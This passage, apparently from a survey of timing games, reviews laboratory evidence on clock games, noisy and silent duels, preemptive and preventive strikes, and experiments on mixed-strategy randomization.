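Nobody should sell before receiving a signal, since the price grows by 2 percent per period while the chance that the true value stops growing is only 1 percent. Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated that sellers in the Baseline and Compressed treatments sold before a signal about 9 percent of the time, and that first sellers across all three treatments did so 29 percent of the time.

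Students were more likely to sell without a signal when the price had been rising for a long time. In Baseline, each additional period before the true value stopped growing raised the chance of such a sale by about 0.3 percentage points for sellers in general and 0.7 for first sellers. Among students who waited for their signal, if the true value stopped growing 50 periods later, the first seller sold about 3.5 periods sooner after the signal and the third seller about 6 periods sooner. The effect was weaker in Compressed.

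Target prices would explain both why students waited less after later signals and why they sold before the signal in long rounds. In a questionnaire after the experiment, most students wrote that they waited for the price to rise by a certain amount after the signal. If they meant a percentage, this is the equilibrium strategy, but if they meant a number of units, they would wait less when the price was higher. A student waiting for a rise of 4 units would wait 40 periods after a signal in period 60, when the price is 3.3, but only 16 periods after a signal in period 120, when it is 10.8. A student who sells whenever the price reaches a satisfactory level would often sell before the signal in a long round.

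In slides about the study, Brunnermeier and Morgan listed two other possible explanations. One is that sellers misjudge the constant 1 percent chance and feel that a crash is overdue when the price has been rising for a long time. The other is risk aversion, which could matter more late in a round, when more money is at stake. Risk aversion that depends only on percentages, like that in the calculation above, would not produce this pattern, because it would shorten the wait equally after early and late signals. Risk aversion would have to grow with the sums involved, which were well under a dollar in most rounds.

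Good judgment may also explain part of the pattern. The fixed wait of 23 periods assumes that the true value could have stopped growing at any time in the last 90 periods. A seller who gets a signal in period 45 knows that growth stopped within the last 45, because the round began only then. This seller is probably one of the first to know, and should wait about 37 periods if rivals wait 23. Roughly a third of the signals in Baseline should arrive before period 90, so some of the longer waits in early rounds were right. After period 90, though, there is no good reason to wait less the later the signal arrives.

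### The same game played live and in advance

In a doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making*, Kang (2010) repeated the experiment with several changes. The 63 participants, from Caltech and the area around UCLA, each played against five computer sellers that followed the equilibrium strategy. The participants knew that the computers would stick to one strategy but not which one. The price grew by 4 percent every quarter of a second, the window was 60 periods, and the equilibrium wait was 21 periods.

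Using computer rivals removed two doubts about the original experiment: whether players sold early because they expected other people to, and whether people who met repeatedly cooperated. According to Kang, the original software grouped the first six students who logged in for each round, so the fastest may have kept meeting one another. Cooperation would have made them sell later than equilibrium, however, and most sold too early.

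Half of the 100 rounds were live. In the other half, participants learned in which period their signal would arrive, looked over the whole price curve without time pressure, and committed to a selling period. These rounds avoid the censoring because every player names a selling period, including those who would have been too late in a live round.

Participants sold sooner in live rounds, by about 2.8 periods (0.7 seconds) among sales that went through, holding the timing of the signal constant. This difference was consistent across people, and its average was about two thirds of the standard deviation of the individual differences. In the war of attrition described earlier, live players also gave up sooner than those who had set a limit in advance.

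Across all committed choices, including the late ones that live play would have hidden, the average wait was 19.2 periods and the median was 16.8. Only the median is reliably below 21. The UCLA group averaged 20.8 periods and the Caltech group 16.8. Censoring therefore explains a good part of the apparent impatience in clock games, as it did in Baseline.

A nearly correct average can hide errors in opposite directions. The timing of the signal mattered again, as participants waited roughly the right length of time after early signals but sold much too soon after late ones. In the committed rounds, they waited about 0.3 periods less for each period that the signal was delayed. Kang's linear fits imply that after a signal in period 30, UCLA participants waited about 35 periods and Caltech participants about 24. The best reply to the computers was to wait about 32 periods, because such an early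 signal puts a seller near the front of the queue. After a signal in period 100, the fitted waits were about 9 and 10 periods, less than half of the 21 that would have been best.

Kang also reanalyzed the original data from the sessions with hidden sales and a 90-period window. In those sessions, the observed wait fell by 0.21 periods for each period the signal came later, almost the same as the 0.19 to 0.20 in the new experiment. This is a strong replication, since the two experiments differed in their rivals, growth rates and speeds. It also casts doubt on the corrected wait of 17 periods, because the correction assumes that everyone aims for one fixed wait. Kang's further claim that the correction is circular is too harsh, since the method assumes only that the wait is constant and estimates its length from the data.

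### Learning to wait

People learned to wait longer in clock games, whereas in the race for a single prize they hurried more with practice. Kang reports that sellers in the original sessions waited about 3 periods longer in the last 25 rounds than in the first 20. In the new experiment, live waits also lengthened in the second half. Committed choices missed the 21-period mark by an average of 18.6 periods in the first 50 rounds and 14.4 in the last 50, which was still far from precise. The UCLA group started further off and improved more.

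The difference from the race may come from the payoffs. An investor who lost the race got nothing and could see what a quicker move would have earned. A clock-game seller who was too late still collected the true value, while one who sold too early saw on the results screen how much more the patient sellers got.

A 2010 working paper, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, reported the same convergence toward equilibrium in two groups of participants. Its model combines learning with an anxiety that grows after the signal arrives. Like the real participants, the simulated players sell too early, wait less after late signals, and sell sooner in live play than when they commit in advance. This match does not show that anxiety caused the behavior, since the target-price habit also produces shorter waits after late signals without any emotion.

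### Does anxiety cause early selling?

Kang and Camerer (2018) measured anxiety directly by recording players' skin conductance in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*. Skin conducts electricity slightly better when the sweat glands become active, which happens within seconds of a stressful event. Waits were again shorter in live games than in equivalent games with a commitment, and shorter waits were associated with more anxiety on this measure.

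This fits the idea that people sell early to escape the unpleasantness of watching a price climb when it could crash at any moment. In committed rounds, people pick a selling time from a static curve, so they have no such suspense to escape. Yet their waits after late signals shrank too, and in Kang's experiment, sales before the signal were even somewhat more common in committed rounds than in live ones. Anxiety during the wait could account for the 0.7-second difference between the two formats, but it is unlikely to be the main reason people sell early.

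Even that gap has other possible explanations. Live players decide four times a second and may make more errors. If errors were the only cause, the gap should close with practice, but in Kang's data it narrowed without disappearing. Boredom is less plausible, because selling early did not end the round, and live players waited longer later in the session, when boredom should have been worst. Some people may also prefer to have an uncertain outcome settled sooner.

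Skin conductance is also an imperfect measure because it rises with any arousal, pleasant or unpleasant. Adam, Krämer and Weinhardt (2012), in *Excitement Up! Price Down! Measuring Emotions in Dutch Auctions*, used it together with heart rate as a sign of excitement. In a Dutch auction the price falls until a bidder accepts it, so a lower price means that the winner waited longer. If more excitement goes with lower prices, as the title suggests, then arousal goes with waiting longer in that game but with moving sooner in the clock game. Kang mentions a similar result from 1982, when James Cox and colleagues found that bidders in live Dutch auctions held out for lower prices than bidders who submitted sealed bids, and suggested that the live bidders enjoyed the suspense.

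A link between arousal and early selling could also run the other way. A player who has decided to sell in the next second may sweat because the sale is near. Or a fast clock may cause both the sweating and the haste. Separating these possibilities requires changing people's anxiety and seeing whether their timing changes too. Alison Wood and Maurice Schweitzer did this with negotiators in a 2009 study that Kang cites. The anxious negotiators made steeper concessions and left the bargaining earlier. This shows that anxiety can make people leave sooner, though the setting had no clock and no crash.

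Kang proposed a comparable test for clock games. If anxiety shortens waits, stressing people only before live rounds should widen the gap between the two formats, and stressing them only before committed rounds should narrow it. Slowing the clock would help test the rival explanation, since players with several seconds per decision should make fewer errors from haste. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence suggests that anxiety accompanies early selling and could plausibly cause a small part of it.

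## Duels and first strikes

A seller in a clock game has to guess what five rivals know and how long they will wait. A noisy duel requires much less guesswork. Two players walk toward each other with one bullet each, and neither can fire unnoticed. Both know each player's chance of hitting at every distance. A player who misses loses, so every duel has one winner and one loser, and the players only have to decide how close to get before firing.

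### The firing rule

Suppose the players take turns either firing or stepping forward. Let p be a player's chance of hitting now and q the rival's chance of hitting on the next turn. A player who fires now wins with probability p. A player who steps forward, and whose rival then fires, wins with probability 1 − q, the chance that the rival misses. Firing now is better if p is greater than 1 − q, so each player should fire on the first turn when p + q is greater than 1.

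In *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions*, Ruffle and Volij (2012) based an experiment on a 20-stage version of the duel. Player 1 can fire at odd-numbered stages and Player 2 at even-numbered ones. The table shows six stages from the middle of one of their duels.

| Stage | Who can fire | Chance of hitting now (p) | Rival's chance at the next stage (q) | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Player 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
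| 6 | Player 2 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 7 | Player 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 8 | Player 2 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 9 | Player 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.17 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.24 |

Player 1 would win 58 percent of the time by firing at stage 7, but 65 percent of the time by letting Player 2 fire at stage 8, because Player 2 hits only 35 percent of the time at that stage. At stage 8, Player 2 wins 35 percent of the time by firing and only 28 percent of the time by letting Player 1 fire at stage 9. Player 2 should therefore fire at stage 8, although the shot will probably miss.

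Under this rule a player looks only one stage ahead, which is enough because both players' aim improves with every step. From stage 8 onward the sum stays above 1, so each player can expect the other to fire at the next opportunity. Before stage 8 each player does better by continuing to walk.

In equilibrium, Player 1 plans to fire at stage 9 and Player 2 at stage 8. Player 1's plan wins at least 65 percent of the time whatever Player 2 does. If Player 2 fires at stage 8 or earlier, the shot misses at least 65 percent of the time, and if Player 2 waits longer, Player 1 has a 72 percent chance of hitting at stage 9. Player 2's plan similarly guarantees at least a 35 percent chance of winning. A duelist who follows the equilibrium plan can therefore ignore the rival's nerve, skill and intentions. Attitudes to risk don't matter because a player can only win or lose, and the joint optimum doesn't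 matter because the players' total winnings are the same however they time their shots.

The rule also implies that if the players walk continuously instead of taking turns, both should fire at the same moment, when their chances of hitting add up to 1. Neither has a reason to fire earlier than the other, even if one is the better marksman.

The more bullets the players have, the earlier the first shot should come. Suppose two equally accurate marksmen walk continuously toward each other, one with two bullets and the other with one. The first shot should come when each has a one in three chance of hitting. If the player with two bullets fires then, they win a third of the time and otherwise face an even duel with one bullet each, so their overall chance of winning is two in three. If the player with one bullet fires, they miss two thirds of the time and then lose for certain, so the player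 with two bullets again wins two thirds of the time. With m bullets against n, the first shot should come at an accuracy of 1/(m + n), and the player with m bullets wins with probability m/(m + n).

Psychologists tested such duels decades before Ruffle and Volij. *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents* (Kahan and Rapoport, 1975) extended earlier work on equally accurate players to duels in which one player was the better shot. Ten pairs of men took part, and each pair played 256 computer-controlled duels over two sessions. Kahan and Rapoport varied the players' accuracy and starting number of bullets.

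### How closely people follow it

Ruffle and Volij recruited far more players, 288 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. After an unpaid practice series, each student played eight series of duels, each against a new opponent. The first player to win five duels won the series and 10 shekels, and the average student could expect about 70 shekels (20 dollars) in all. The experiment used four accuracy tables, twice each, so that students couldn't rely on a habit such as always firing in the middle.

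Each student typed in one of ten possible stages instead of walking toward the opponent in real time, and the computer let whoever had picked the earlier stage fire. The researchers therefore recorded both players' plans in every duel, which avoids the censoring that occurs in clock games and races.

Students chose the equilibrium stage 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choice. They were within one stage of it 88 percent of the time, and the average error was 0.63 stages. The equilibrium stage was the most common choice in every version of the game. It was also the best reply to what the other students actually did, so these two standards for judging whether a move was early or late gave the same result.

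The average error of 0.63 stages counts early and late choices alike, but some of the other figures help separate them. In equilibrium, each duel has a designated shooter, such as Player 2 in the table, and the other player plans to fire one stage later. Both players chose correctly in 35 percent of duels. The shot came at the equilibrium stage in 41.3 percent, because in another 6.3 percent the designated shooter chose correctly and the other player planned to wait longer than necessary. If designated shooters chose correctly 56.1 percent of the time, as students did overall, then in a further 14.8 percent of duels they chose correctly but the other player fired too soon.

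By this estimate, players who should have held fire erred early more than twice as often as they erred late. The result would reverse only if designated shooters chose correctly much less often than their rivals, less than about 48 percent of the time against 65 percent. Against a rival who follows the rule, firing one stage early lowers a player's chance of winning by 2 or 7 percentage points, depending on the accuracy table, while planning to wait too long has no effect because the rival fires first. The estimate does not show whether the designated shooters' own mistakes were early or late.

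When the rule is simple and the rival's goal is clear, most people fire at about the right time, though those who should let the other player shoot sometimes fire instead. Shots might come earlier in a live duel, since clock-game players sold sooner in live rounds than when they committed in advance. Ruffle and Volij attribute the errors to poor choices rather than poor execution, since nerves have little effect on typing a number.

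Students also adjusted to their opponents. After a rival had planned to fire late, they chose later stages in the next duel, and later ones still if the rival had been late by two or more stages. This makes sense if the rival will do the same again. If Player 2 will wait until stage 12, Player 1 can wait until stage 11 and raise the chance of a hit from 72 to 79 percent. Ruffle and Volij note that Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang found a similar reaction in repeated centipede games in 1998.

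### Why learning was slow

The share of equilibrium choices rose by about 2 percentage points from one series to the next, or roughly 15 points over eight series, and by about 1 point from one duel to the next within a series. Ruffle and Volij had expected slow progress because the result of a duel is a poor guide to whether a player chose correctly. A Player 2 who fires at stage 8, as the rule requires, loses 65 percent of the time, and one who wrongly waits until stage 10 still wins 28 percent of the time.

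Higher stakes improved play only slightly. Students chose the equilibrium stage 4 percentage points more often in duels where a one-stage mistake lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points than in those where it lowered it by 2. Students also seemed to play better in duels that mattered more to the outcome of the series, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for learning.

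Familiarity with a role may have mattered more. The experiment mainly tested a theorem from the 1970s that a player's chance of winning a series is the same under many rules for assigning the better role in each duel. Students chose the equilibrium stage about 62 percent of the time when the winner of each duel was Player 1 in the next, or when one student was Player 1 for the first five duels, but only about 51 percent of the time when the role alternated or went to the loser. Under the two more successful rules, students usually faced the same decision several times in a row, which probably made it easier to improve.

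The theorem nevertheless held up well. The student who began as Player 1 won between 54.5 and 58 percent of the series under all four rules, against a prediction of 56.2. The published version, *First-mover advantage in best-of series* (Ruffle and Volij, 2016), reports the same contrast between equal outcomes and unequal play. Both students in a series made mistakes at about the same rate, so the mistakes largely canceled out. In 65 percent of duels at least one student chose the wrong stage, yet the results alone would suggest that the students timed their shots perfectly. Studies of real rivalries could be misled in the same way, because researchers often know who won but not what either side had planned.

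### Attacking out of fear

A duelist knows that the rival wants to win, and can follow a plan that limits the damage. Someone who doesn't know whether the other side means harm has neither advantage. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game to isolate this problem. Two players each have a red button. The first to press pays a small cost, while the other loses a larger sum and can no longer press. If nobody presses, nobody loses anything.

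Neither player gains from attacking a peaceful rival, so the only selfish reason to attack is fear that the rival will. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking reduces a player's payoff by 1 and being attacked reduces it by 10. A player who thinks the rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking expects to lose 0.5 by waiting and should not attack. At 20 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 2, so attacking is the better choice. The break-even probability is the loss from attacking divided by the loss from being attacked, here 10 percent.

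This game has one equilibrium in which both players wait and another in which both rush to press. Unlike the duel, it has no plan that is good whatever the rival does. A player who waits may lose 10, and one who presses may lose 1 needlessly because the rival would never have attacked. The victim of an attack cannot retaliate. If retaliation were possible, pressing first would offer less protection and peaceful players would have less to fear.

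Nearly half of the participants who could attack each other did so. Either fear or spite could explain this, since an attack hurts the other player more than the attacker. To separate the two, the researchers paired some participants with an opponent who could not attack. Only one of these 26 participants attacked, whereas a person acting out of spite would have attacked in both cases. The sample is small, but a drop from nearly half to one in 26 is hard to explain by chance.

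So many people pressed that the attackers may have judged their situation correctly. With the invented costs above, a player whose rival will attack half of the time loses 5 on average by waiting and about 1 by pressing at once. Both players can then choose sensibly and still end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. The fear did not depend on any history between them. Simunovic and colleagues found that the attack rate did not vary with whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group, when the groups were arbitrary and created for the experiment.

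In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, an experiment with a group version of the game, Song (2023) found that people facing a possible threat felt intense fear but also intense hope, and that their preemptive behavior did not change. Fear is therefore an unreliable predictor of whether people will strike.

### Needless fights when strength is private

In the button game, players are unsure what the rival will do. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' fight-or-flight game, they are also unsure who would win. Each of two players privately learned their own strength, drawn at random from 0 to 1,000 in every round. If either player chose to fight, the stronger one won 10 points and the weaker one lost 10. If a player fled in time, they got nothing and the other got 10 points plus a bonus of −6, 6 or 12, depending on the version. If one player fought and the other fled at the same instant, the fleeing player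 escaped 10 percent of the time.

With a negative bonus, a strong player earns more by winning a fight than by letting the rival escape, which explains the split-second decisions described earlier. With a positive bonus, strong players do best to hold back, because they earn more if the rival flees than if they win a fight. According to the researchers' formulas, when the bonus is 6, about 35 percent of players should flee just before time runs out. Another 18 percent should flee at the very end, when the strongest 47 percent fight.

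Weaker players escaped more often when the game had a clock. Some of the 360 participants played a version without one, in which both players chose between fighting and fleeing. With a bonus of 6, the weaker player escaped in 15 percent of matches without the clock and in 38 percent with it. With a bonus of 12, the figures were 18 and 45 percent. Fights were 15 to 26 percentage points less common with the clock, and players earned more on average.

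Yet a sizable minority fought in the first moments even when the bonus was positive. Fighting early can never earn more than waiting, because a player who waits can still fight at the end, and the rival may flee in the meantime. Even the strongest possible player, who wins every fight, would have earned 14 percent more by waiting when the bonus was 6 and 42 percent more when it was 12. Weaker players who fought early lost more than that. Early fighting became less common over the 40 rounds but did not disappear.

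Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested several explanations for early fighting. The short steps of the clock did not cause it, because early fights also occurred in a follow-up with 168 players and only four periods of five seconds each. A taste for fighting is also unlikely to be the main reason, since people would then have fought less when it became more expensive, and they fought early about as often with a bonus of 12 as with a bonus of 6. Neither physical strength nor two measures of the joy of winning predicted early fighting. A questionnaire score for social dominance predicted it in the follow-up but not in the original experiment. Mistakes on the test about the rules also predicted it in the follow-up.

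The researchers conjecture that some people arrive with a general belief that striking first is advantageous, which is often true outside the laboratory. The game gave them little opportunity to unlearn it. Censoring misleads players as well as researchers, because someone who fights in the first second never finds out that the rival would have fled in the ninth. In Ruffle and Volij's duels, players had trouble recognizing a mistake because luck decided the result, while here an early fighter who won had no sign at all of having made one.

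### Striking before the balance shifts

Players can also fear what a rival will be able to do later. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, distinguish a preemptive war, which a country starts because it expects an imminent attack, from a preventive war, which it starts to stop a rival from becoming strong enough to threaten it. Their experiment removed the fear of attack by letting only one side start a fight.

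A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight cancels all offers, costs each player 5 tokens and gives the winner a prize of 20. The declining player's chance of winning a fight falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second, whereas a duelist's aim improves with waiting.

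The declining player earns 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average by fighting at once, but at most 10 by keeping the peace. The rising player can offer all 10 tokens of the first stage but has no reason to give anything in the second, because by then a fight is worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player, who would also forfeit the tokens already accepted. The declining player therefore can't rely on a promise of a fair share later and should fight. Both could do better if the rising player could make a binding promise, since a fight destroys 10 of the 20 tokens.

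A first-stage fight is worth exactly 10 tokens to the declining player when the chance of winning is 75 percent, so the player should fight if the chance is higher. Lowering the chance from 80 to 70 percent makes peace possible. If a fight costs 9 tokens instead of 5, the required chance rises to 95 percent, and if it costs 1, it falls to 55 percent. Abbink and colleagues tested these variations with students in Nanjing, who played 20 rounds each. Other versions kept the original numbers but either let players exchange messages for two minutes before each round or paired the same two players throughout. The table shows how often the declining player fought in the first stage.

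| Version | Should the declining player fight? | Fought, all offers | Fought after an offer of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (80% chance, cost 5) | Yes | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 70% chance of winning | No, if offered at least 9 | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Cost of 9 | No, if offered at least 7 | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Cost of 1 | Yes | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Original with messages | Yes | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Original with the same partner | Yes | 37.4% | 32.5% |

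In theory, the change from 80 to 70 percent should have taken fights from certain to nonexistent, but it lowered the fight rate by only about 16 percentage points. Some fights in the 70 percent version were reasonable responses to low offers. The clearly needless ones came after an offer of 10 tokens. A quarter of declining players fought even then, although a fight was worth only 9 tokens on average and carried a 30 percent risk of losing tokens.

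Many players also kept the peace when fighting would have earned them more on average. In the original version, more than half accepted an offer of 10 tokens, although fighting was worth 11. They may have preferred a certain payoff to a gamble, or they may have seen half of the 20 tokens as a fair share. When a fight cost only 1 token and was worth 15 on average, most refused the same offer, so fairness had a limited effect when it meant giving up more tokens.

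In the original version, the rising player's promises about the second stage were not binding, and they had no influence on whether the declining player fought. In another version the computer enforced the promises, which should have ended the fighting, but the rate of fighting fell only to 44.3 percent. One reason is that rising players promised less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 percent of cases, and about 60 percent of those offers led to a fight. Of the offers totaling 11 or more, 32 percent still led to a fight.

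Two minutes of non-binding written conversation reduced fights further, to 28.9 percent. Many pairs appear to have agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 percent of the time without messages but only 31 percent with them, even though a rising player who broke the agreement could keep the whole second pot.

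## Hidden moves and the need to be unpredictable

In a noisy duel, a player loses nothing by announcing the equilibrium plan. For two equally good marksmen, that plan is to fire once each has an even chance of hitting. In a silent duel, a player cannot hear the rival miss, so having a plan the rival can foresee is a disadvantage.

The standard silent duel runs from time 0 to time 1. Each player has one bullet, and a shot at time t hits with probability t. The first player to hit wins 1 and the opponent loses 1. If both miss, both get 0.

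### Why a fixed date loses

Suppose a player always fires at 0.5 and the rival knows it. The rival fires a moment earlier and hits half the time. When the rival misses, the player does not notice, fires at 0.5 as planned, and also hits half the time. The player therefore wins a quarter of the duels, loses half and draws the rest. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) puts the average loss at about 0.25.

Firing earlier makes it less profitable for the rival to shoot first but more profitable for the rival to wait. If the rival knows that a player will fire at time t, the rival can fire just before, and the player loses t² on average. The rival can also wait until time 1 and fire without any risk of missing, and the player then loses 1 − 2t on average. A player who fires at 0.3 loses 0.09 to the first response and 0.4 to the second. The two losses are equal, at about 0.17, when the player fires at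 √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A player who fires at any other fixed time loses more to a rival who knows it.

Two players who kept adjusting to each other would never settle. If one fires at 0.5, the other wants to fire just before, the first then wants to fire slightly before that, and so on down to about 0.414, where waiting until time 1 is better than undercutting again. But the best response to a player who waits until time 1 is to fire just before the end, and the undercutting starts again.

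### Choosing the date at random

The solution is to choose the firing time at random, with probabilities that leave the rival no profitable response. Let H(t) be the probability that the rival's plan produces a hit by time t, and h the probability that it produces a hit at all. A player who fires at t wins if the rival has not yet hit and the player's own shot hits, which has probability t(1 − H(t)). The player loses if the rival has already hit, or if the player misses and the rival hits later, which has total probability H(t) + (1 − t)(h − H(t)).

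A player is willing to randomize only if every time in use gives the same average result. Both players use the same plan and one's gain is the other's loss, so that result must be zero. Setting the two probabilities equal and rearranging gives

H(t) = (1 + h)/2 − h/(2t).

At time 1 the rival has fired its only bullet, so H(1) must equal h. This gives h = 1/2, and the formula becomes H(t) = 3/4 − 1/(4t). H reaches zero at t = 1/3, so neither player fires before then. After that, H grows at the rate 1/(4t²). A shot at t hits with probability t, so the probability density of the firing time must be 1/(4t³). This density integrates to 1 between t = 1/3 and t = 1, as required.

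Ha reaches the same density with a longer derivation, and Alpern and Howard reach it by measuring distance as the chance of missing. They trace its publication to a 1959 book by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The table shows the outcome of firing at a given time against a rival who follows this plan.

| Firing time | Wins | Loses | Both miss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | −0.2 |
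| 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

A player who fires at a time t of 1/3 or later wins and loses with equal probability, (1 + t)/4, so the average payoff is zero. Firing before 1/3 loses 1/2 − 3t/2 on average. For example, a player who fires at 0.2 is sure to shoot first but misses 80 percent of the time, and the rival then hits in half of those cases, so the average loss is 0.2.

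The average firing time is 1/2, because h = 1/2 and the chance of a hit equals the time of the shot. This is the same average as in the noisy duel, but firing times are far from evenly spread. A quarter of shots come before 0.38, half before 0.45 and three quarters before 0.58, and only about 7 percent come after 0.8. Both players miss in a quarter of duels.

### Late starts, more players and private information

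Players do not need to randomize if their first opportunity comes late enough. Ha works out a version in which neither player can fire until some starting time. A start before 1/3 changes nothing. If the start comes after 1/2, both players should fire immediately, because a player who waits is likely to be hit before firing. If it comes between 1/3 and 1/2, each player should fire immediately with some probability and otherwise wait. With a start at 0.4, that probability is 62.5 percent, and the wait should last until at least 0.5. A shot just after the start would be barely more accurate, and the rival would probably have fired already.

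The earliest shots come sooner when there are more competitors. In Alpern and Howard's version, marksmen shoot at separate targets and share the prize if everyone misses. With n marksmen, the earliest shot has a success rate of 1/(n + 1), or one in three with two marksmen and one in seven with six. Each marksman misses half the time when there are two and about 70 percent of the time when there are six.

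How hard a problem entrants should attempt also depends on what happens when everybody fails. If nobody receives anything in that case, as in most research tournaments, neither of two entrants should ever attempt a problem that they have less than a 41 percent chance of solving. Under the sharing rule, they would sometimes attempt one with a 33 percent chance. With four entrants and no prize when everybody fails, the lower limit is about 22 percent.

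When players cannot see each other's moves, they need to randomize their timing only if they know everything else about each other. In the race for a single prize and in clock games with hidden sales, players could follow a fixed rule because their private costs or signals already made their timing hard to predict. Players in the silent duel have no such private information, so they have to randomize to be unpredictable.

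Hiding military strength can also deter attacks. Abbink (2019) had pairs of players buy weapons over several rounds, and the better-armed player could pay to strike and destroy almost all of the other's earning power. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons. Because the experiment hid a rival's strength rather than the timing of an attack, it supports secrecy in general but not randomly chosen dates.

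### The missing silent-duel evidence

The psychologist Amnon Rapoport ran most of the early laboratory duels. Rapoport (2017) lists four such studies, published between 1973 and 1976. Kahan and Rapoport use "complete information" to mean that duels are noisy, so the 1973 study, *Decisions of timing in conflict situations of incomplete information*, was probably about silent duels.

The last of the four is *Decisions of timing in experimental probabilistic duels*, by Rapoport, James Kahan and William Stein. Its title doesn't indicate whether the duels were silent or noisy, or how close the players' firing times came to the solution. There appear to be no later laboratory experiments on silent duels. The theory has had a complete answer since 1959, but the evidence on whether people come close to it is mostly from games in which they choose what to do rather than when to do it.

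### Randomizing with cards

Barry O'Neill designed the best-known test in 1987. Each of two players holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show a card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and Player 2 wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time. Player 1 then wins 40 percent of the rounds. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and Player 1 won about 41 percent of them. Player 1 showed the joker about 36 percent of the time and Player 2 about 43 percent.

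The win rate is a weak test of the theory, even though these averages appear to support it, because two players who showed all four cards equally often would still give Player 1 a win rate of about 44 percent. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reexamined O'Neill's data in 1990 and found that individual players departed from the equilibrium proportions and that their choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. An unpredictable player's next card should not depend on anything the opponent has seen.

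Later experiments with similar games have led to the same dispute. In many of them, players did not match the equilibrium proportions and generally did not get closer with practice. Other researchers accept that players don't match the proportions exactly but still think they roughly describe how people play.

Experts seem to do better in their own field than in the laboratory. Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that top tennis players won about equally often whether they served to the opponent's left or right, as they should in equilibrium. But the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random. However, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, who also ran the duel experiment with Ruffle, reported in 2008 that professional soccer players stayed close to equilibrium in laboratory card games while students did not.

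That finding did not hold up well. Wooders reanalyzed the soccer players' data in 2010 and found that those who had shown a card too often in the first half of the session tended to show it too rarely in the second. Such corrections bring the totals close to the equilibrium proportions, but an observant opponent could exploit them. Also in 2010, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley reported that the professionals they tested did not play the equilibrium in the laboratory.

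### Why people fail to randomize

One possible reason is that people cannot produce random sequences. The tennis players' excessive switching suggests this, since people commonly think that a random sequence should alternate more than it does. Jason Shachat tested this in 2002 by letting players set the proportions from which their card was drawn, so they didn't have to randomize themselves. They still did not choose the equilibrium proportions. The inability to randomize may explain why choices depend on earlier rounds, but it cannot fully explain why the proportions are wrong.

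In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found little sign that people generally dislike leaving a decision to chance. They asked participants to choose between the same gambles several times in a row and told them that the question would be repeated. A large majority gave different answers at least once, even though they had no opponent to deceive. Many people are evidently willing to mix their choices, but they may not mix them in the proportions that a game requires.

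Players also often have little to gain from playing better. If Player 2 in O'Neill's game shows the joker 43 percent of the time and the other cards equally often, a Player 1 who always shows the joker wins 43 percent of the rounds instead of 40. Over 105 rounds, that is about three extra wins, and only if Player 2 never notices. The incentive is even weaker in the silent duel. Against a rival who follows the solution, a player who fires at 0.5 every time earns exactly as much as one who randomizes perfectly. The habit hurts the player only when the rival detects it and responds.

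Randomizing is a mistake against predictable rivals. If most people fired at about 0.5, a player who fired slightly earlier would earn 0.25 on average, while one who used the equilibrium plan would average zero. Players may therefore depart from equilibrium because they have correctly judged that their opponents are not following it either. To distinguish this from poor judgment, researchers must compare players' choices with the best reply to their actual opponents.

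*Heuristic centred-belief players* (Wolff, 2025) provides such a comparison. Two players each choose one of three prizes, 27, 30 or 33, and receive it only if the other chose a different one. Each plays only once, so nobody has to produce a random sequence or hide a habit. The table shows the choices of 168 participants and what each choice would have earned on average against them.

| Prize | Equilibrium share | Observed share | Average earnings against the observed choices |
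|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 26% | 31% | 18.6 |
| 30 | 34% | 21% | 23.7 |
| 33 | 40% | 48% | 17.2 |

In equilibrium, all three choices would earn 19.9. Here, the most popular choice earned 28 percent less than the least popular one, so participants could have earned more by choosing differently. People chose the second-highest prize less often than in equilibrium in all 18 versions of the experiment.

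Wolff traces much of it to about a quarter of participants, who avoided the middle of the range because they expected their opponent to choose from it. They tended to reason the same way in another game. Wolff also cites an auction experiment by Paolo Crosetto and colleagues (2020), in which participants knew that a computer would choose its bid at random, with all bids equally likely. Most still reported that bids somewhere in the interior of the range were the most probable.

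### Mixed groups of predictable people

A group can be unpredictable even if few of its members are. Suppose that a third of duelists always fire at 0.36, a third at 0.45 and a third at 0.65. A stranger from this group is about as hard to predict as a single player who chooses among the three dates at random. But someone who meets the same duelist repeatedly can learn when that duelist fires and exploit it.

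*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) provides evidence of this from a game without a firing date. Players could switch at any moment between an aggressive strategy, hawk, and a peaceful one, dove. Hawk does best against dove, but two hawks do badly against each other. When all players were matched within one pool, the overall mix of strategies came close to the equilibrium in which players randomize.

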